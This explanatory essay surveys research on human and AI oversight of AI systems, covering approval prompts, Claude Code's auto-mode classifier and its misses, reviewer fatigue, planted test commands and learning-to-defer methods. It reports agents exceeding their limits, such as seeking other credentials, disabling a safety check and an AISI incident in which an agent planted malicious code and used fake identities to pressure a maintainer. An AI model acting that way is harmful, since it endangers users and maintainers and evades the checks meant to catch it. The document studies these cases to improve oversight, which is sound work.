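In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about factual claims, bias, deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans by AI agents. Without AI help, the most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and about 63% for Gemini. It was right 61.7% of the time when people chose among up to three answers from Sonnet, and 64.5% when Gemini divided the question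 into parts and suggested answers to most of them.

Although average accuracy changed little, people did much worse with help on questions that Sonnet got wrong. They were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% with its suggestions. Results with Gemini were similar. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. The way the researchers assigned people to conditions does not establish that the help caused these differences, but the DeepMind experiments also suggest that it can. AI help can weaken oversight even when it raises overall accuracy, because an overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors.

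*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can give against defendants who fail to respond. People working without the assistant did worse than it did on every legal requirement. People working with it caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than following its wrong advice hurt them. The reviewers had specific requirements to check one by one, which may have made errors easier to see.

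### Is judging easier than producing?

AI models often find it easier to check answers than to produce them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions. All three judged steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports a wider gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model that answered only 15.7% of questions correctly. A much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. That figure doesn't separate how often the critic caught errors from how often it raised false alarms, so a critic that objected to everything would also score well if most of the answers it reviewed were wrong.

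*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several reasons why work can be easier to judge than to produce. Some problems, such as sudokus, take a long search to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. Another reason is taste, since people can recognise great prose without being able to write it or explain what makes it great. Neither reason guarantees that someone can tell whether a medical claim is true.

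The second study by Recchia and colleagues includes a rough test with people. In it, 106 participants checked an AI's answers, and ten others researched the same questions without seeing any. The ten scored 73%, so having an answer to check gave the larger group almost no advantage. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their wrong answers easy for AI checkers to reject. Stronger models contradict themselves less often, so checkers miss more of their errors. Checking also takes little work only after someone has written down what counts as correct, according to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), and models can leave out acceptable answers when they write the list of correct answers themselves.

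People may not recognise the right answer even when an AI suggests it. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right. On a test about deceptive AI behaviour, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time.

### When the helper makes the same mistake

A model that has learned a false fact will probably accept it when reviewing someone else's work, and one that overlooks a requirement when writing code may overlook it again when reviewing code. Using a different company's model only partly solves this, because companies train their models on much of the same material. Shi and colleagues measured how far errors coincided on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). The score was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and models.

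One reply is to train the critic specifically to find faults. McAleese and colleagues trained critics this way, and the critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Such critics can therefore find errors that people miss, but the result doesn't show how many errors both the raters and the critics missed.

Debate offers another reply, since it gives even a copy of the same model an incentive to attack the answer. But the copy can't expose an error it fails to detect. Using different models may help. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one model judge a debate and discuss it, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. With a mix of models, they gave up wrong answers more often.

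A shared mistake is less likely to corrupt evidence from outside the model. In the DeepMind study, software checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI could not make up quotations, though it could still choose misleading ones.

People's errors differ most from the AI's when they haven't seen its answers, so there is more to gain from combining their answers with the AI's. In the data from Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided people would have beaten Sonnet by 12.7 percentage points. Once people had seen Sonnet's suggestions, the largest possible gain was about 7 points.

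## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A person approving an agent's action has a much smaller judgment to make than someone judging a debate or checking facts. But approval prompts appear so often, and so few of them matter, that many people stop reading them. Anthropic now has a second AI model do most of the approving in Claude Code, its coding agent.

### From proposed command to execution

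In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files in its working folders without asking. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software stops it before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Suppose the agent wants to delete a folder of old test results:

1. The model writes the command and asks the software to run it.
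2. The software compares the command with the user's rules. A "deny" rule blocks it, and an "allow" rule lets it run without a prompt.
3. If no rule settles the matter, the software pauses the agent and shows the user the command.
4. The user allows it, refuses it, or allows it and tells the software not to ask again.
5. If the user allows it, the command runs, and the model sees the result and chooses its next step.

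Refusing a command stops only that command, so the agent may try to achieve the same goal another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

The prompt may also give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them per session.

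### How carefully people answer

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about approval prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

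Developers who carefully review an agent's code are not necessarily careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that chance could explain. Reviewing the code can't make up for careless approvals, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

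Knowing about the dangers did not make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and see more approval prompts. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new files) were less likely to approve several of the riskiest actions without close review, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

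Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts in actual use. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

The 97% figure does not prove that people are careless. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to show them a dangerous command and see what they do.

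### Giving the decision to a classifier

Anthropic's replacement for manual approval is called auto mode. A classifier, which is a second model, decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take:

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's narrow allow rules cover, but the software ignores rules broad enough to let any code run.
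- Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks the action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the full process wrongly flagged 0.4%. However, the second check also let more bad actions through. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

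The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from influencing the classifier's decision with its explanations, and keeps malicious instructions hidden in web pages from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier also misses some useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

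In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared record of earlier work.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. If it has no way to ask a user for approval, it ends the run.

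This fallback is useful when an agent keeps trying to exceed a limit, or when false alarms have left it stuck. It doesn't help when the classifier allows a dangerous action, because it counts only blocked actions.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, citing an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

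The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had stopped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had stopped every command that either the person or the classifier objected to, it would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People would have to answer every prompt to add those 0.6 percentage points, and the estimate assumes they would stay as alert once they knew a classifier was also checking.

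The testers were least useful on the commands the classifier missed. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Correlated errors removed more than half of the small benefit expected from a second reviewer.

Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue probably explains some of the fall, but it can't explain why about five out of six testers who saw the command early approved it.

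The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a database. Anthropic also does not report how many different dangerous commands it used. Nor does it report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their performance cannot be fully compared with the classifier's.

Using clearly dangerous commands may also have favoured the classifier. Many real mistakes are harmful only because the user did not want them, and a user knows what they wanted while the classifier has to infer it. Employees had refused some of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test. A person might therefore add more than 0.6 points in cases that depend on the user's intentions, but the experiment did not test this.

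Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that companies' tests of their own products often lack independent replication, complete denominators and fair comparisons. Outside tests have found weaknesses in the classifier, some of which Anthropic has since reduced. The software developer Simon Willison is convinced that constant prompts make people careless, but would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

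The evidence from real use is observational. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But people who approve actions manually may do riskier work, and the flagged sessions may not represent sessions in general.

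Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It conceded in its earlier account of auto mode that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Real people usually catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, unlike the imaginary reviewer of head scans, whose catch rate stayed the same. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

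*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from everything else did not reliably change. The shift averaged about 1.8 standard deviations, although smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. There was no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

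Someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands may therefore refuse the next one only if it looks very alarming. This inference is by analogy, since judging a command takes more than spotting a shape. But it fits the low catch rate early in Anthropic's sessions, when the testers had had little time to get tired but already had reason to expect ordinary commands.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some obvious remedies that have failed in the laboratory. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Studies of having two people search have had mixed results. Forcing users to wait a few seconds before they can click "allow" might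 not achieve much either.

People approve some bad actions even when bad actions are common. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who approved actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of those seven, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They may have done better because bad actions were much more common, because the study took only about 11 minutes, or because the prompts described each action in plain language.

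Another 44 participants saw prompts for only ten of the actions, which a model had selected for human review. The ten included all seven actions that went too far, but these participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

Many of them may have understood what the assistant was doing and not minded. Most (84%) let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task, but only 30% let it post publicly that they were travelling. In any case, a model that passes a suspicious action to a person provides less protection than one that blocks it if the person then approves the action.

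### Planting test cases

Airports use software called Threat Image Projection to measure how often screeners catch threats. It inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot the picture learn at once that it was a test, and in the United States those whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain.

Anthropic's planted commands served the same purpose. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points. But a manager can learn almost nothing about a particular tester from one planted command per person, and would need many more to judge individuals.

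Planted cases can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one part, they added 50 extra trials, many or all of which contained a T, and showed the students the right answer after each. The students then found more Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. An earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets also improved detection but increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

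The feedback on planted cases is probably not why they work. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Becker and colleagues concluded from a later experiment that planted cases help by making targets seem more common. A developer who approves commands all day and sees nothing break also learns that danger is rare, and planted commands could counteract that.

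However, when people searched for both Ts and Os, the planted cases helped most with whichever letter was planted more often. Reviewers who saw only planted commands to delete files might therefore get better at noticing deletions but still miss a command that sends passwords to an outside server. Planted cases may also not be the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

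### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they are not yet in the middle of something else, and they are well placed to judge whether it is what they wanted.

These percentages don't measure how often users catch mistakes, because users may reject a plan after thinking of something better, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans contained mistakes. Still, developers often notice problems that a plan could expose. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% when its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command.

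But a plan can't reveal how the agent will react when something goes wrong. Anthropic gives several examples from its own use of Claude:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.
- A deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with the check turned off.

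A user could have read and sensibly approved a plan for any of these tasks. Plans also leave out details that the agent fills in later. When one user asked an agent to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

It therefore makes sense for people to approve the plan and for a classifier to check the commands. The agent can also check in with the person when it departs from the plan. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted this check-in, compared with 34% of other developers. It only works if the agent, or software monitoring it, detects that the plan no longer applies.

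### A harmful contribution that people refused

People can stop a determined agent when they have more time and better ways to check its actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters deliberately switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent submitted the code as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if the project's maintainer accepts it. It also created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who still refused.

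A student named Sinan Can Demir had warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent altered the code, argued with him, and then used a second fake account to vouch for the change. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious.

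Unlike most people who answer approval prompts, Demir could spend time on a single change and test what the code did without relying on the agent's account of it. Organisations could give reviewers similar conditions for a few important actions, but not for hundreds of commands a day. One success is also too little evidence to estimate how often people would catch such an attack. AISI concluded that the margin had been narrow in several cases and had depended on human vigilance.

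Reviewing pull requests can become routine too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the change.

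Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If the agents improved, the reviewers may have been right to approve more of their work. Planting known faults in some pull requests would help show which explanation is correct.

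## Choosing which cases go to a person

Reviewers can take more care when they see fewer cases, but something has to choose which ones they see. The usual method is deferral, in which a machine decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Claude Code's fallback to manual approval is a crude deferral rule based on a count of blocked actions. Most research deals with single decisions instead, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, because researchers can compare both the machine's answer and the person's with the correct answer.

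### From a confidence threshold to a comparison

The simplest rule uses only the machine's confidence. Suppose the head-scan tool gives each scan a probability of bleeding, and the hospital sets thresholds at 10% and 90%. The tool reports "no bleed" below 10% and "bleed" above 90%, and passes everything in between to a radiologist. Jain and colleagues used a rule of this kind for their fact-checker, with a cut-off of 62%.

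A confidence threshold sends cases to a person without accounting for whether the person will do better than the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. The threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

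A better rule compares the two. For a case x, let M(x) be the chance that the machine's answer is right and P(x) the chance that the person's answer is right. Let c(x) be the cost of a review, measured in errors, so that a cost of 0.1 means ten reviews are as costly as one wrong answer. The machine should pass the case on when

P(x) − c(x) > M(x)

If the radiologist has an 85% chance of being right and the tool 80%, the scan should go to the radiologist when review carries no penalty. If review carries a penalty of 0.1, the scan should stay with the tool, because the penalty exceeds the 0.05 gain in accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that, without a penalty, sending each case to whichever is more likely to be right gives the fewest errors on average. They add that the person may know things the machine doesn't, which is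 one reason the person can be more likely to be right on a given case even when the machine is very good.

### Training the decider and the router together

In practice, nobody knows M(x) or P(x), so engineers estimate them from past cases that have both a correct answer and a person's answer. One option is to train a model to decide cases and then train a separate router to choose who decides. Madras and colleagues train both together to reduce the loss of the whole system:

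L = Σ [(1 − s) × ℓ(y, machine's answer) + s × ℓ(y, person's answer)]

The sum runs over all past cases. The correct answer is y, and the loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. The router sets s to 1 if it sends the case to the person and to 0 if it leaves the case with the machine, so each case adds only the loss of whoever decides it.

If the person's loss were the same on every case, each deferral would add a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues show that the method would then be equivalent to the older approach, in which a machine declines to answer when it is not confident enough. A confidence threshold therefore makes sense if the person does equally well on every case.

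Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, which don't work on a router that can only output 0 or 1. Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each scan, the network divides a total of 1 between "bleed", "no bleed" and "defer". If q is the share it gives to an option, the loss on one case is

L = −log q(y) − [person was right] × log q(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Since −log q is large when q is small, the first term penalizes the network for giving a small share to the correct answer. The second term penalizes it for giving a small share to "defer", but only on cases the person got right.

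Suppose that among scans the network can't tell apart, 70% show a bleed and the radiologist reads 90% correctly. The loss is lowest when the shares are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, which gives 37% to "bleed", 16% to "no bleed" and 47% to "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the scan goes to the radiologist. If the radiologist read only 60% correctly, "bleed" would have the largest share and the tool would decide. The network has in effect learned to compare P(x) with M(x).

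Joint training helps most when the model is too simple to do well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag describe an example with two groups of cases and an expert who is always right on the larger group. A simple model trained on all the cases may do badly on both groups. Joint training can instead fit the model to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

This specialisation can also be a weakness. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against joint training because it makes the machine worst at the cases it usually passes on to people. If the reviewers are away, the machine has to decide those cases itself. A hospital that can't guarantee a radiologist at night would have good reason to train the tool on all cases.

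### Spending a fixed amount of review time

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 scans and a radiologist with time to read 100. Some scans are blurred because the patient moved, which makes them harder to read for both the radiologist and the tool. Others are of patients who have had brain surgery, and for these the radiologist can look up what the surgeon did. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that the tool's confidence matches its accuracy in each group.

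| Type of scan | Number | Tool right | Radiologist right | Radiologist's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient moved | 100 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Earlier brain surgery | 100 | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| Ordinary | 800 | 98% | 96% | −2 points |

A confidence rule sends the radiologist the 100 scans where the patient moved, because the tool's confidence is lowest on those. The comparison rule instead sends the surgery scans, where the radiologist's advantage over the tool is largest, and the two lists have no scan in common.

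| Who decides | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Tool decides everything | 909 |
| Radiologist reads the 100 least certain scans | 914 |
| Radiologist reads the 100 scans with the largest advantage | 934 |
| Radiologist reads everything, if there were time | 923 |

Having the radiologist read 100 scans prevents five errors under one rule and 25 under the other. The two rules' lists would overlap more in a hospital where the radiologist was best at the scans that were hardest for the tool.

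Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that, for any given machine and review budget, the best policy ranks cases by the machine's expected loss minus the person's. It then sends the person the highest-ranked cases until the budget runs out or the person is no longer expected to do better than the machine.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tried a similar ranking on photographs of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors and 4% for the algorithm, but about 3.5% when the photographs were divided between them. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs. Predicting both the algorithm's and the doctors' errors worked better than using the algorithm's uncertainty alone. Some of the gain came because automating part of the work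 left time for several doctors to grade each remaining photograph.

When there are several reviewers, the system also has to choose among them. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) describes a method that estimates each expert's chance of being right on a case and can pick a group of experts to consult. But if one expert is best at everything, a rule that assigns each case separately will send that person all the work.

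Alves and colleagues avoid this by assigning a whole batch of cases at once, with a limit for each reviewer. Suppose Ana would be right 95% of the time on the first case and 90% on the second, while Ben would be right 90% and 60% of the time. If each can take one case, Ana should take the second, even though she is more accurate on the first, because Ben is much less accurate than she is on the second. In tests on applications for bank accounts, the method reduced a weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average, with a missed fraud counting much more than a wrongly rejected applicant. The method needed only one analyst's decision on each past case. However, the nine fraud analysts in the tests were simulated.

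### How much review two similar agents need

How much review an AI agent needs depends partly on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a person reviewed every verdict with confidence below a threshold.

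They define the reliability of the combined system as

R = k × a + (1 − k) × h

where k is the share of cases the agent keeps, a is its accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test it. To qualify at a target of 76%, an agent's estimated reliability had to be high enough for the lower confidence bound to reach 76% as well.

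On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 was right on about 78% of the cases people didn't review and Sonnet 5 on about 84%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

Comparisons at a single target can be misleading because some agents used only a few confidence levels, so the nearest available threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required. This doesn't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 had higher estimated reliability and also sent fewer cases to review.

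No clinician reviewed the cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that h, the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer, was 90%. An organisation using the method can measure h by recording whether each reviewed case ends with the right answer. They also calculated the lowest h at which each agent would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital whose reviewers succeeded 75% of the time could therefore use Sonnet 5 at its chosen threshold, but not GPT-5.4.

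Using a single value of h also favours the confidence threshold, because it assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every case, when they may struggle with the same records as the agent. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that h may change with the threshold, since a stricter selection may leave people with harder cases.

### Errors the machine is sure about

If a machine is confidently wrong, both rules will usually leave the case with the machine. The 800 ordinary head scans in the example include 16 errors, and neither list of 100 contains any of them. The problem was much larger in the patient-record study, where 16% to 26% of each agent's answers were wrong even on the half of cases where it was most confident. Gemini models gave a confidence score of 100% on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate right from wrong answers that have the same score.

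Raghu and colleagues showed that a separate model can estimate the machine's errors. But that model learns from past cases, so it may miss a new kind of error.

### How deferral changes the reviewers

Many studies of deferral combine a machine's answers with answers that people gave earlier while working alone. This assumes that people would give the same answers to cases a machine had passed to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians.

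The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a breathing emergency that can have several causes at once. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. After three cases without AI, some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. For the others, the system withheld the wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

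| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. The cases without AI always came first, so the order may explain part of the difference. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would let some of them through.

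Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession, and the study was too small to compare them reliably.

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

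The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images, passed on by a deferral method, into smooth and not smooth. People correctly classified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. They also classified galaxies that weren't smooth less accurately when those were the more common type.

This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. The explanation came from an exploratory analysis, so a manager can't be sure which bias reviewers will have. Warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven would take little effort, but the experiment didn't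 test such a warning.

### Out-of-date estimates of reviewers' accuracy

Even a good estimate of P(x) can go out of date within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the false alarm rate on mammograms rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites another in which radiologists' catch rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. A router based on early results would keep sending cases to people who had become much less accurate.

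Mou and colleagues built a router that takes into account whether the expert's recent answers were right. It beat ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts were simulated. In use, such a router can learn about the expert only from cases it has passed on, and only after someone has checked the answers. If it stops sending scans to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that the radiologist has recovered. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also has to learn from human feedback that arrives late and covers only deferred cases.

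### Who sets the threshold

Somebody has to choose the review budget, the cost of a review and how much worse one kind of error is than another. These choices determine which cases people see. In the head-scan example, if the cost of a review were set at 0.1, the radiologist would see none of the scans in which the patient moved, even with enough time to read them all.

A company can therefore reduce human oversight without changing anyone's formal authority, by sending reviewers fewer cases. The reviewers could still overrule the machine on every case they received, but they would have no way to know about the others.

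A router can also limit people's influence for good reasons. Madras and colleagues suggest deferring fewer cases from a group if the doctor is more biased against it than the model is. This might make the decisions fairer, but it takes cases away from the doctor because of how the doctor would probably decide them. The doctor should at least know this is happening, and someone other than the system's operator should be able to inspect the threshold and call up any case.

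### Random audits of the cases the machine keeps

One remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cases that the machine would otherwise keep. This gives reviewers some chance of catching even the errors that the machine makes with high confidence. If the hospital sends the radiologist the 100 surgery scans, the other 900 contain about 61 errors. A random audit of 90 of those scans would include about six errors. Audits of this size correct few errors, but they help estimate how often the machine is wrong on the cases it keeps.

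An audit that finds no errors is weak evidence of a low error rate if it covers only a few cases. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. They would need to check 300 cases without finding an error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

Audits also take time away from deferred cases. If the radiologist spent 20 of the 100 readings on audits, 20 surgery scans would stay with the tool, and about five more of the 1,000 scans would get a wrong answer. At that pace, 300 audits would take 15,000 scans. The hospital could get more from the same effort by checking the most dangerous types of case more often, as long as it corrected for this when estimating the overall error rate. For example, if it checks one in ten scans in a group, each error it finds there should count as about ten.

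Audits would also show how reviewers perform on cases the router never sends them. If the hospital mixed audited scans with deferred ones and didn't label either, reviewers would see a more normal mix and could no longer infer that the tool's confidence had been low. That might reduce the effects that Jabbour and Pesenti found, but neither experiment tested it.

Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the machine's. The hospital also needs a separate way to find out which answer was right, such as a follow-up scan, because a radiologist who makes the same mistake as the tool will record the tool's answer as correct.

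## One person deciding with one AI's advice

Most people who work with an AI adviser see its advice while they are still deciding, whereas reviewers in an audit can answer before seeing the machine's answer. The result of an advised decision then depends on which advice the person accepts. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without checking it enough, leads to overreliance. People who distrust machines tend towards underreliance.

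### Three people with the same adviser

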